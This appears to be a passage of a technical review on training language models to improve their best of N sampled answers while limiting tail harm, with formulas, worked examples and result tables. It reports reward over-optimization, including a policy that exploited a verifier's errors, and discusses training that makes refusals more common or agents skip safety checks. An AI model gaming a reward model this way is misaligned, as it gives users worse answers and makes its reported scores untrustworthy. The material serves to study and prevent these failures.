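The left side is the effective reward for a success. With N = 4, this reward is 2.9 on a problem that the trained model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 on one that the model solves 90% of the time. The next table applies the equation to three problems, with $\beta = 0.5$.

| Success rate before training | After training for one answer | After training for the best of four |
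|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 10% | 45% | 40% |
| 50% | 88% | 61% |
| Average after training, one attempt | 47% | 42% |
| Average after training, four attempts | 72% | 84% |

With four attempts, the whole advantage comes from the hardest problem. The policy trained for one answer does better on the other two problems, however many attempts it gets.

Experiments on mathematics followed the same pattern. Matrenok and colleagues trained two models on one set of problems and tested them on AIME 2026, a harder competition. The gains from ordinary training shrank as the number of attempts grew. Training for the best of two or four answers usually produced a smaller gain on a single attempt but did better with many attempts.

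### Estimating the weight from a group of samples

The first training methods designed for best-of-N came from Google DeepMind in December 2024. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, derived several versions. The simplest applies when answers are either right or wrong. It trains only on correct answers and weights them by

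$$\frac{N q^{N-1}(1-q)}{1-q^N}$$

where $q$ is the model's failure rate on the problem. With N = 32, the weight is 0.85 for a problem that the model fails 99% of the time, 0.13 for one it fails 90% of the time, and practically zero for one it fails half the time.

A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters initially solved 61.6% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test within 16 attempts. Standard reinforcement learning lowered that share to 59.8%, while training for the best of several answers raised it to 67.1%. A related version of the method raised the share of mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts from 60.0% to 67.0%.

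These formulas for right-or-wrong answers do not apply to graded rewards, such as the share of tests that a program passes. Graded rewards can matter, though. When Bagirov and colleagues trained their programming model with GRPO and rewarded only programs that passed every test, its success rate on single attempts fell from 21.1% to 9.2%.

For graded rewards they used an estimator called max@k, which Walder and Karkhanis had derived earlier in 2025. It takes the $n$ sampled responses, forms every possible subset of $k$, and credits each response with the highest reward in every subset that contains it:

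$$\tilde r_i = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| = k}\ \max_{j \in S} r_j$$

With rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and $k = 2$, there are six pairs. The top response belongs to three of them, each with a maximum of 3, so its credit is 9/6 = 1.5. The responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 get credits of 1, 1 and 1.17. Subtracting the average leaves only the top response with a positive weight.

Unlike the calculation with an estimated $F$, the raw credits give an unbiased gradient, meaning one that is correct on average over many batches. But $k$ has to be smaller than $n$. With $k = 4$, the only subset contains all four responses, so each gets a credit of 3, and subtracting the average reduces every credit to zero.

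Subtracting an average can also bias the gradient, because each response's own reward affects that average. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, designed a baseline that keeps the gradient unbiased and makes the weights in each batch sum to zero. It reduced gradient noise and gave better results than using weights that do not sum to zero.

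Developers also like to make several updates with each batch of samples. After the first update, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, so each subset needs a correction factor. Each response has a ratio, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and the factor is the product of these ratios across the subset. Computing this product for every subset would take too long, so Bagirov and colleagues replaced it with 1 plus the sum of the ratios' differences from 1.

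This approximation assumes that the policy has barely changed. For a subset of six responses that each have a ratio of 1.05, the true factor is 1.34 and the approximation gives 1.30. If each ratio is 0.8, the true factor is 0.26 and the approximation gives −0.2, so the update would push in the wrong direction. The code limits the size of the deviations to guard against this.

The table shows the average share of tests that the best program passed on two sets of coding problems.

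| Training | CodeContests, one attempt | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.397 | 0.688 | 0.339 | 0.586 |
| GRPO, three updates per batch | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| max@k, three updates per batch | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

The max@k method had the best results with 128 attempts, but much of its lead over basic GRPO came from reusing each batch. With three updates per batch, GRPO closed 43% of the gap on CodeContests and 73% on LiveCodeBench.

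TailRL doesn't require choosing N. It divides the credit for each stretch of the reward scale equally among the sampled responses that score at or above the top of that stretch. With rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, three responses share the credit for the first stretch, two share the second, and the top response receives all the credit for the third. The top response's total is therefore 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 1.83. Ramasubramanian and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, this method combines the gradients for every N, weighting each by 1/N.

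TailRL assumes that equal differences in reward matter equally. That is reasonable for speedups or for the share of tests passed. A learned reward model's scores have no such natural scale, and stretching the top of their range would change what TailRL optimizes.

In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) proposed a method that needs less computation. They multiply GRPO's usual weight, the reward's distance from the group average in standard deviations, by $N P^{N-1}$, where $P$ is the share of responses with a lower reward. For the four example rewards and N = 4, this gives weights of 0, −0.03, 0.22 and 2.26. This method gives the worst response zero weight, whereas the exact gradient discourages it.

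The difference comes from an approximation in the multiplier, which includes the effect of a response's probability on its own chance of being the best of N but omits the effect on other responses' chances. This omission makes no difference when answers are scored only as right or wrong. With graded rewards, making one good answer more likely can take probability away from another good answer, and the method leaves out that loss.

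Ousherovitch and Tewari tested the best-of-N version only on models that generate proteins. In one task, the model had to design a protein whose hydrophobicity (tendency to repel water) complemented that of a given protein. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave an average reward of 7.26 for one attempt and 8.89 for the best of 32. Training for the best of four gave a lower average for one attempt, 5.82, but a higher average for the best of 32, 9.94.

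### Training for more answers than a group contains

A product might pick the best of 128 answers, but few training runs have enough compute to generate 128 for every prompt. An estimate based on a small group is then unreliable. With the four example rewards and N = 16, the exact formula gives the top response a weight of only 0.16. If those four rewards were the whole distribution, 16 attempts would almost certainly include the top one, so making it more likely would help little. The four samples contain no information about better answers that 16 attempts might find.

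In *What should post-training optimize?*, Li and colleagues fill this gap with an assumption. Their method, Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA), treats the top of the reward distribution as the tail of a normal distribution. From $m$ samples, the developer takes the top quarter and calculates its lowest reward $r$, its mean $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$. The predicted best of N is

$$V_N \approx \mu + c_N\,\sigma$$

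where $c_N$ is about 2.7 for N = 128. Differentiating this prediction gives each response in the top quarter a weight proportional to

$$(R - r) + \frac{c_N}{2\sigma}\Big[(R-\mu)^2 - (r-\mu)^2\Big]$$

and all other responses a weight of zero.

Suppose the top four of 16 rewards are 5, 6, 7 and 10. Their mean is 7 and their standard deviation is 1.87, so the predicted best of 128 is about 12. The weights for these four responses are 0, −1.2, −0.9 and 8.6. The responses with rewards of 6 and 7 get negative weights because they reduce the estimated spread. Li and colleagues set negative weights to zero before subtracting the group's average, so the version they tested differs from the one in their proofs.

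The assumption that rewards follow a normal distribution fails when rewards have a maximum. If the top four programs pass 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of their tests, the formula predicts that the best of 128 will pass 115%. The assumption is more plausible for reward model scores. Li and colleagues compared the scores between the 80th and 99th percentiles with a normal distribution and found a close fit for about 86% of prompts. But they did not check the fit above the 99th percentile, where the best of 128 responses falls 72% of the time.

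They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to follow general instructions, with 64 samples per prompt for every method. The scores come from the reward model used in training.

| Training method | One answer | Best of 16 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | −1.13 | 8.40 | 12.15 |
| Standard GRPO | 0.45 | 9.28 | 13.12 |
| max@k | −1.63 | 8.30 | 12.19 |
| Chow and colleagues' method | −1.72 | 8.18 | 12.01 |
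| Compute Aligned Training | −0.80 | 8.76 | 12.48 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 9.88 | 13.72 |

TEA had the highest score in every column. The paper emphasizes its lead of 1.57 over the simpler form of GRPO, but its lead over standard GRPO is 62% smaller. All three earlier best-of-N methods scored lower than standard GRPO, even for the best of 128 answers. The team tested its own implementations of these methods on one small model, so the results are weak evidence against the methods in general. But they do show that details such as how an algorithm scales its weights can matter more than whether it targets best-of-N.

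Changing the target N also had a different effect than the theory suggests. If the tail is normal, the bound on the gradient's average error grows with $\sqrt{\log N}$, so raising the target from 128 to 512 should increase the bound by only 13%. A model trained with a target of 128 beat the simpler GRPO by 1.52 points on the best of 512 answers, but one trained with a target of 512 beat it by only 0.46. Li and colleagues conclude that the target controls how strongly training emphasizes the tail, and that a developer should not simply set it to the number of answers used in deployment.

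Matrenok and colleagues avoid large groups in another way. Before training, they sample a set of responses to each prompt from the reference policy and use it to calculate the transformed rewards, so each update needs only one new response per prompt. On mathematics problems, the method matched an estimator that sampled two or four responses per prompt, and the preparation added at most 5% to the training time. The method is weaker on very hard prompts, because if the initial set contains no correct answer, the developer cannot tell whether the model would succeed once in 1,000 attempts or never.

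### What users who see one answer can lose

Improving the best of several answers doesn't help a user who sees only one. Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned two copies of Mistral-7B on mathematics problems, one in the ordinary way and the other to solve each problem at least once in 64 attempts. The table shows the share of problems each copy solved.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
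| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8% | 29.6% | 37.9% | 59.8% |
| Fine-tuning for 64 attempts | 13.5% | 28.5% | 38.7% | 67.6% |

The specialized model does better only at eight attempts. Its disadvantage on single attempts is not much larger than each figure's standard error of about 1.6 points, but the protein task and the CodeContests results also show one.

Single answers do not always get worse. TEA improved them too, and one of Chow and colleagues' methods raised accuracy on single attempts from 22% to 26%. In these cases, training shifted the whole distribution upward. A developer can check for a loss by testing single answers separately, and can include the mean in the objective if they get worse.

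Generating N answers also takes about N times as much computation as generating one, and an unreliable selector can waste much of it. Before training, Chow and colleagues' Gemma model produced at least one correct answer in 32 attempts on 60.0% of the mathematics problems. When a learned verifier chose among the 32, its choice was correct on only 26.8%. The verifier chose a wrong answer in more than half of the cases where the model had found a correct one, so better selection could have helped that model far more than better candidates.

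### When the scorer overrates an answer

Choosing the highest-scoring answer also favors answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model gives one answer in 200 a very high score by mistake. A single sample has a 0.5% chance of being such an answer, but the best of 128 samples has a 47% chance. Training for best-of-N then gives these answers the largest weights and makes them more common. This is reward over-optimization, and training on the upper tail encourages it more directly than training on the mean.

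Chow and colleagues found that selection affected accuracy even without training. At high temperatures, where the model's answers are more random, choosing among more answers lowered accuracy. Larger sets of answers contained more bad ones that the verifier wrongly rated as good. At very low temperatures, accuracy improved with more answers.

In more recent experiments, Li and colleagues asked another model, DeepSeek-v4 Pro, to choose the better of two answers, one from TEA and one from another method. Each was the answer that the reward model had ranked best of 128. The table compares DeepSeek's choices with the reward model's scores for 250 prompts per row. "Simple GRPO" does not divide by the standard deviation.

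| Comparison | TEA's lead in reward | Reward model favors TEA | DeepSeek favors TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, against simple GRPO | 1.57 | 78.4% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, against standard GRPO | 0.59 | 62.8% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B on a different set of prompts, against simple GRPO | 1.82 | 67.2% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, against simple GRPO | 3.54 | 72.8% | 57.6% |

DeepSeek favored TEA in every comparison, so at least some of the improvement seems real. But it always favored TEA by less than the reward model did, and 54.4% of 250 prompts could be due to chance. TEA's largest lead in reward was with Qwen3-4B, where its lead in DeepSeek's judgment was one of the smaller ones.

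This is consistent with over-optimization but does not prove it. Random errors by DeepSeek would also move its results toward 50%, and no people judged the answers. If over-optimization were severe, TEA's advantage should shrink as the reward model chooses among more answers. In the main experiment, DeepSeek picked TEA's answer on 60.8% of prompts when the reward model chose the best of 128 answers, 56.4% for 256 and 58.0% for 512. These differences are too small to establish a trend.

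One remedy is to calibrate the rewards. Matrenok and colleagues replaced a response's raw score with the share of reference responses that it beats, and InfAlign also works with ranks. An answer with an extremely high score then gets no more reward than any other answer that beats all the reference responses. But calibration keeps the answers in the same order, so an answer that the reward model wrongly ranks first stays first.

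To correct the reward model's ranking of top answers, the developer can sample from the current policy, ask people to compare the highest-scoring answers, and retrain the reward model before continuing. Dai and colleagues collected new comparisons in each round of Safe RLHF, though not specifically among top-scoring answers. Comparisons between top answers are hard to collect because finding two such answers may take dozens of samples, and people may struggle to say which of two very good answers is better. Bai and colleagues' reward model was also less accurate on their best responses.

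Chow and colleagues' remedy is to include the verifier's mistakes in training. The verifier chooses among 32 answers, but the reward depends on whether the chosen answer is correct, so the policy learns to avoid wrong answers that the verifier would choose. This raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 26.8% to 30.8%. Selecting answers by the true reward during training helped less, because the verifier made the choice at test time. Rewarding the policy for the verifier's score also did poorly, probably because the policy exploited the verifier's errors.

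This approach requires correct answers to the training problems, which exist for mathematics and for programs with tests. Most requests for advice, explanation or writing have no answer key, so developers still need people to judge the answers that the reward model ranks highest.

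## Combining both goals in one training run

No published training run appears to have both improved a model's best answers and limited its worst harms. The closest method is Google's InfAlign, which Balashankar and colleagues used to improve best-of-N helpfulness and worst-of-N harmlessness, but in separate runs with separate reward models. A developer who wants both in one model has to assemble an objective from published parts and settle several details without direct evidence.

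### Training for either tail with ranks

InfAlign starts by turning rewards into ranks, a step called calibration. Before training, the developer samples $K$ responses $z_1, \dots, z_K$ to each prompt from the reference policy. The calibrated reward of a new response $y$ is the share of these that it beats, with ties counting as half:

$$u(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) > r(x,z_i)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) = r(x,z_i)\}\Big]$$

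The experiments used $K = 100$. On any prompt, a response that beats 90 of the 100 gets 0.9, however widely the raw scores vary.

The developer then applies a function $\Phi$ to the rank $u$ and uses the result as the reward in ordinary RLHF. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor proportional to $e^{\Phi(u)/\beta}$. If no two responses tie, the reference policy's ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, so the same expression gives the distribution of ranks after training. The developer can therefore calculate how well a candidate $\Phi$ will work without training a model.

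Balashankar and colleagues looked for the $\Phi$ that would make the trained model's best-of-N answer beat the reference model's most often. The slope of this $\Phi$ at rank $u$ is $N^2 F(u)^{N-1} u^{N-1}$, where $F(u)$ is the share of the trained policy's responses that rank at or below $u$. At the start of training $F(u) = u$, so for N = 4 the slope is $16u^6$, which is 0.25 at the median, 8.5 at the 90th percentile and 16 at the top. For the worst of four, the slope is the mirror image, $16(1-u)^6$.

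Finding the exact function takes repeated calculation because $F$ depends on the trained policy. A simple exponential does almost as well:

$$\Phi_t(u) = \begin{cases} e^{tu} & \text{if } t > 0 \\ -e^{tu} & \text{if } t < 0 \end{cases}$$

A value of $t = 10$ suits the best of four responses, because raising a response's rank from 0.9 to 1 then adds 148 times as much reward as raising it from 0.4 to 0.5. For the worst of four, $t = -10$ is suitable, since raising the rank from 0 to 0.1 then adds 148 times as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6.

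The team trained PaLM-2 S on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. InfAlign's best-of-4 win rate against the reference model for helpfulness was up to 3% higher than that of the best earlier method, and its worst-of-N win rate for harmlessness was up to 5% higher. A larger reward model, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, judged the responses. Each run had only one of the two goals, so the results do not show whether one model could make both gains. A win rate also measures how often a response wins, but not by how much, so the harmlessness result does not show that the worst responses became less harmful.

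Adding the transformed helpfulness rank to the transformed harmlessness rank is a poor way to combine the two runs, because ranks measure harm poorly. If someone asks for a cake recipe, all of the reference policy's responses are safe, but the one ranked last still gets the full penalty. If the reference policy nearly always complies with a dangerous request, the mildest of its harmful answers ranks near the top. Ranks also hide rare harms. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses is missing from 90% of calibration sets of 100, and a response worse than all 100 gets a rank of 0 whether it is slightly worse or catastrophic. Ranks still suit helpfulness, but a limit on harm needs a scale where the same score means the same amount of harm on every prompt.

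### A joint run with length in place of harm

One published experiment, in *OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trains on the tails of two different scores, though one of them is response length rather than harm. The paper develops a gradient estimator for any weighted sum of sorted scores. The estimator weights each response by the average value of the small groups that contain it, minus the average value of groups drawn from the other responses. Putting all of the sum's weight on the top rank gives best-of-N, and spreading it over the lowest ranks approximates CVaR.

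They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, with four responses per problem. Training rewarded correctness in the best two responses and penalized length in the longest two. For comparison, they trained the same model with GRPO, using correctness minus a length penalty as the reward for every response. The penalty on each of the two longest responses was twice GRPO's penalty per response, so the total weight on length was the same. The table shows the average share of problems solved on five tests.

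| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 77.2% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 42.3% | 77.6% |
| OrderGrad, correctness only | 40.6% | 79.8% |
| GRPO with length penalty | 15.7% | 33.1% |
| OrderGrad with length penalty | 40.3% | 77.8% |

With OrderGrad, the length penalty eliminated extremely long responses and lowered the success rate by only 0.3 points with one attempt and 2 points with 256 attempts. With GRPO, the model's responses became too short to solve most problems. Penalizing only the tail of a second score, in this case the longest responses, can therefore lower the success rate much less than penalizing the whole distribution.

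Harm would be a harder test than length because most groups of four contain no harmful response, while every group has two longest responses. A program can also measure length exactly, but a cost model makes mistakes about harm. Wrong answers tended to be the longest, so the length penalty fell mostly on responses that were worth discouraging anyway. A harmful answer, however, may be the one that the reward model scores highest.

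### A best-of-N objective with a limit on tail harm

The objective below is a construction from the published parts. It maximizes best-of-N helpfulness subject to a limit $d$ on the CVaR of cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_X\big[V_N(X)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$$

Here $V_N(x)$ is the expected highest reward among N responses to prompt $x$, and $C$ is the cost of a single response, pooled over prompts.

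CVaR is awkward to limit directly because the responses in the tail change as the policy does. The threshold formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev avoids this. For a fixed threshold $\eta$, define a transformed cost

$$\tilde c_\eta(c) = \eta + \frac{(c - \eta)_+}{\alpha}$$

CVaR is the smallest mean of $\tilde c_\eta(C)$ that any threshold gives, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde c_\eta(C)\big] \quad \text{for every } \eta$$

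If the mean transformed cost is at most $d$, then CVaR is at most $d$. With $\eta$ fixed, the tail limit is a limit on the expected transformed cost, similar to Safe RLHF's limit on expected cost.

The only error a badly chosen threshold can cause is rejecting a safe policy. Policy A, introduced at the start, has 990 responses at a cost of −4 and ten at +6, so its CVaR for a tail share of 1% is 6.

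| Threshold $\eta$ | −5 | −4 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean transformed cost | 105 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Any threshold from −4 to 6 gives the exact value. Setting it 2 points too high adds 2 to the estimate, while setting it 1 point too low adds 99, because ordinary responses then count as excess harm. A developer who is unsure should therefore start with a slightly high threshold, but it must be below $d$ or no policy will pass.

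Fixing the threshold also simplifies the mathematics. If the policy can be any distribution over responses, the best-of-N value is concave in the policy and the limit is linear. The multiplier method then finds the best policy, provided that some policy is strictly within the limit. If training also adjusts the threshold, there may be several local solutions.

For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 10%, one policy has a cost of 20 in 5% of responses and 0 otherwise, and another always has a cost of 10. Both have a CVaR of 10. A policy that follows each half the time has a CVaR of 12.5, so it exceeds a limit of 10 that both originals meet. Training could get stuck near one kind of policy when the other is better. Comparing runs with different starting thresholds would help detect this.

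### The weight on each response

With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the limit, the update is the average of $w_i \nabla \log \pi(y_i|x_i)$, where the weight on response $i$ is

$$w_i = \underbrace{A_N(R_i)}_{\text{best-of-N}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,(C_i - \eta)_+}_{\text{tail harm}} \;-\; \underbrace{\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x_i)}}_{\text{KL penalty}}$$

$A_N$ is the best-of-N weight from the previous section. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much lost best-of-N reward a one-point reduction in CVaR can offset. When $\alpha$ is 1%, dividing by it makes the penalty 100 times as large, which compensates for the rarity of tail responses.

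Suppose a group has rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, N is 4, and the best answer is 2 points over the cost threshold. The table gives the weights for $\alpha = 1\%$, with the group's average subtracted and the KL penalty left out.

| Reward | Cost above threshold | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.72 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.66 | −0.16 | 0.34 |
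| 2 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.53 | 0.03 | −1.47 |

Without the limit, training encourages only the harmful answer. At $\lambda = 0.01$, it mainly encourages the best safe answer. At $\lambda = 0.02$, every safe response gets a positive weight, even the useless one with a reward of 0. If that response were a refusal, training on this group would make refusals more common.

### The training loop

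The full procedure has eight steps.

1. Choose N, $\alpha$ and the limit $d$. Set $\eta$ near the reference policy's $1-\alpha$ quantile of cost, but below $d$, and set $\lambda$ to a small positive number.
2. Draw a batch of prompts. Give each prompt an importance weight, its share of deployment traffic divided by its share of the training mix.
3. Sample $m$ responses to each prompt from the current policy, and score every response for reward and cost.
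4. For each prompt, estimate the best-of-N weights $A_N(R_i)$ and subtract their average.
5. Compute the excess costs $(C_i - \eta)_+/\alpha$ and subtract their average over the same prompt's responses.
6. Combine the two with the KL term to get $w_i$, multiply by the importance weight and update the policy.
7. Let $q$ be the weighted share of costs above $\eta$. Change $\eta$ by $\kappa_\eta(q/\alpha - 1)$, where $\kappa_\eta$ is a small step size.
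8. Raise $\lambda$ if a moving average of the transformed cost is above $d$, and lower it if the average is below. Return to step 2.

In step 7, if $\alpha$ is 1% and 3% of costs are above the threshold, the threshold rises by $2\kappa_\eta$. If no costs are above it, the threshold falls by $\kappa_\eta$. The policy and the threshold are both updated to improve the same expression, so the multiplier is still the only variable updated against the policy.

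The multiplier update uses a noisier cost estimate than in Safe RLHF. In a batch of 512 responses with $\alpha = 1\%$, one additional response 10 points over the threshold raises the estimated transformed cost by almost 2 points. The moving average in step 8 therefore needs to cover many batches.

Experiments with simulated robots show how tail limits can fail. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried to bring the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes (the CVaR) below 25. They tested four families of constraints, including multipliers that responded to CVaR, in a navigation task with many hazards. As the penalties grew, the robots' task reward fell toward zero, yet the average cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130. In some running tasks with a speed limit, several methods met the CVaR limit without a collapse in reward.

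Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail limit works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Such episodes were common in the running tasks, but in the navigation tasks the safe episodes were either rare or unsuccessful. Their evidence is a pattern across a few tasks, but a developer can check for the same pattern in a language model before training. If the reference policy rarely responds to sensitive prompts in a way that is both helpful and below the cost threshold, training will have few examples to reinforce apart from refusals.

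### Which prompts count toward each goal

A developer can measure both goals on the same prompts or use separate pools, such as ordinary questions for helpfulness and dangerous requests for harm. Separate pools are simpler, but they leave refusals unpenalized on any prompt that looks dangerous, much as Bai and colleagues' red-teaming data did. Measuring both scores on every prompt rewards the policy for answering borderline questions.

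On a plainly dangerous request, however, the best-of-N term gives its largest weight to the most complete harmful answer, and the penalty has to outweigh that reward. One solution is to make one reward depend on another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for an easy goal only if the response also passes a threshold on a harder one, because models otherwise tend to pursue the easy goal whatever the weights. Here the condition should be reversed, so that helpfulness counts only if the cost is below a set level, and the response otherwise gets the lowest possible reward. The best-of-N term then gives its largest weight to the best acceptable answer, which can be a safe alternative. The disadvantage is that an excellent answer loses all credit if the cost model wrongly flags it.

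The mix of prompts also changes the meaning of $\alpha$. If dangerous requests make up 10% of the mix and cause all the harm, an $\alpha$ of 1% covers the worst 10% of responses to those requests. If the developer adds ordinary prompts until dangerous requests are only 5% of the mix, the same $\alpha$ covers the worst 20%. The developer can avoid this by setting a separate limit for dangerous requests, with its own tail share and multiplier.

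### Normalizing the two signals

If a developer adds the penalty to the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, one very harmful response can remove almost all the difference between good and poor answers in the rest of the group. In a group of eight, a response with a huge penalty gets a normalized weight of about −2.65, and the other seven get about +0.38 each, whether they are good or poor. The result is nearly the same for a penalty of 200 as for one of 2,000, so raising $\lambda$ further has almost no effect.

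*TAP* shows this in agents that carry out harmless tasks with hidden hazards. After ordinary GRPO training, three models caused harm in at least 99% of the test episodes that contained a hazard. With a penalty eight times as large, they still caused harm in 94% to 96%. *TAP* notes that groups without an accident contain no penalty, so training on them still encourages the agent to skip safety checks.

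Normalizing the two signals separately helps. Liu and colleagues give an example with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the pair weights of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response earns one reward or both. Normalizing each reward before adding them doubles the weights to −1.41 and 1.41 when the other response earns both. In mathematics experiments that also rewarded short answers, this raised accuracy on AIME problems by up to 6.3% compared with GRPO. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) recommends the same order for constrained training, because otherwise changing one multiplier also changes how much the other goals count.

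But that method uses yes-or-no costs. With graded costs, dividing by each group's standard deviation would discard severity: if only one response in a group were over the threshold, it would get −2.65 whether it was over by 0.1 points or 50. The combined objective should normalize rewards within each prompt, because their scale is arbitrary, but divide excess costs by one constant for the whole run, so that the multiplier still works as an exchange rate between reward and excess cost.

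*TAP* normalizes rewards within groups, even when harm is at stake, so that the worst responses keep dominating the update. It weights each response by $e^{-2\tilde r}$, where $\tilde r$ is the normalized reward. Without normalization, the worst responses lose their extra weight as the policy's responses become more alike. One model caused harm in 57% of hazardous episodes with normalization and in almost 100% without it. A constrained method can also counter this loss through $\lambda$, which keeps rising as long as the tail is over the limit.

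### Where the tail samples come from

With eight responses per prompt and an $\alpha$ of 1%, each prompt has 0.08 tail responses on average, and 92% of prompts have none. The limit is therefore workable only if responses are pooled across prompts. A batch of 4,096 responses contains about 41 tail responses at 1%, but only four at 0.1%.

The two goals also require different uses of that budget. Best-of-N needs many responses to each prompt, and the max@k estimator needs more responses than the N it targets. Finding harm that is concentrated on a few prompts requires many different prompts. The table shows three ways to divide 4,096 responses. Its last column assumes that one prompt in 500 always gets a harmful response.

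| Prompts × responses | Largest N for max@k | Prompts with a response in the worst 1% | Chance that the batch includes an always-harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 8 | 7 | 7.7% | 64% |
| 128 × 32 | 31 | 27.5% | 23% |
| 64 × 64 | 63 | 47.4% | 12% |

The figures for prompts with a response in the worst 1% assume that the tail responses are spread evenly over prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* reports that, with $B$ prompts and $m$ responses to each, the error in its CVaR gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/(Bm) + 1/B$. More responses per prompt reduce only the first term, so beyond a point the developer needs more prompts. One compromise is to use large groups of responses on a small set of prompts for helpfulness and small groups on a larger set for harm, then add the two updates. The policy would still get both signals in every round, but the developer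 should also use some prompts for both goals so that the policy can't go back to refusing without penalty.

Another option is to make hazards more common during training. In two of the tests in *TAP*, 10% of episodes at deployment contain a hazard. *TAP* raises this to 40% in training and reweights the episodes to match deployment, so each episode with a hazard counts for 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and each one without counts for 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The batch contains four times as many hazardous episodes, but the objective stays the same.

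In a chat, the developer can include more prompts that tend to produce harm but cannot switch on a rare failure of the policy itself. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a second model to find low-reward outputs. If the second model writes a certain harmful response 20% of the time and the policy writes it 0.1% of the time, that response should have a weight of 0.005 (0.1/20). The weights correct for this difference in frequency, but a type of harm that the second model never writes gets no penalty, however often the policy produces it.

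Reusing old samples takes less compute. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's variants, a quarter of each training batch came from the 10% of stored steps with the highest cost. For a language model, stored responses need the same kind of correction, because the policy's probability of writing them changes during training. They are also biased toward failures the policy has already stopped making.

### Limiting every answer or only the selected one

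The CVaR limit in the objective applies to every sampled response, but users may see only the one with the highest reward. Suppose 2% of responses are harmful. If they also score highest on helpfulness, best-of-16 returns a harmful one whenever the 16 samples include at least one:

$$1 - 0.98^{16} = 0.28$$

So 28% of the selected answers are harmful. If harm and helpfulness are independent, selection doesn't change the rate of harmful answers, which stays at 2%. If harmful responses always score lowest, almost none of the selected answers are harmful. The average harm of a single sample is the same in all three cases.

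| N | Harmful responses score highest | Harm independent of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 8% | 2% |
| 16 | 28% | 2% |
| 128 | 92% | 2% |

To bring the 28% back to 2%, the developer would have to cut the harm rate of single responses about 16-fold, to 0.13%.

A similar rule holds for CVaR. The chance that at least one of N samples belongs to a given set of responses is at most N times the chance for a single sample. No method of selection can therefore make any response more than N times as likely, and

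$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_{\text{selected}}) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha/N}(C)$$

A developer can control the worst 1% of answers selected by best-of-16 by limiting the worst 0.0625% of all samples. This holds for any selector, even one that always picks the most harmful answer. But only two or three responses in a batch of 4,096 fall in that worst 0.0625%.

The developer can instead limit the harm of the selected answer directly. The developer forms subsets of N responses, finds the response with the highest reward in each, and penalizes every response in the subset by that answer's excess harm. A response's total penalty is its average over the subsets that contain it, as with the credits in max@k. An excellent safe answer then gets a smaller penalty than a mediocre safe one because it beats harmful answers that would otherwise be selected, so the limit on harm also rewards improving the best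 safe answers.

Limiting harm only in the selected answer ignores harm in the answers that the selector rejects. A policy could write harmful responses 10% of the time and still meet the limit, as long as they always ranked last. Anyone who saw a single sample would have a 10% chance of getting a harmful one. The limit should apply to every response if users can see several candidates, if some requests get only one answer, or if the developer might later change the selector. If the product always discards the other candidates, limiting only the selected answer gives the policy more freedom. A product that combines these uses needs both limits, with a multiplier for each.

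The selector can also account for harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* trades off reward against harm while generating answers, without changing the model's weights. If a product ranks candidates by reward minus a multiple of a harm score, the best-of-N term in training should use the same formula. Otherwise the model learns to write answers that the product will not select.

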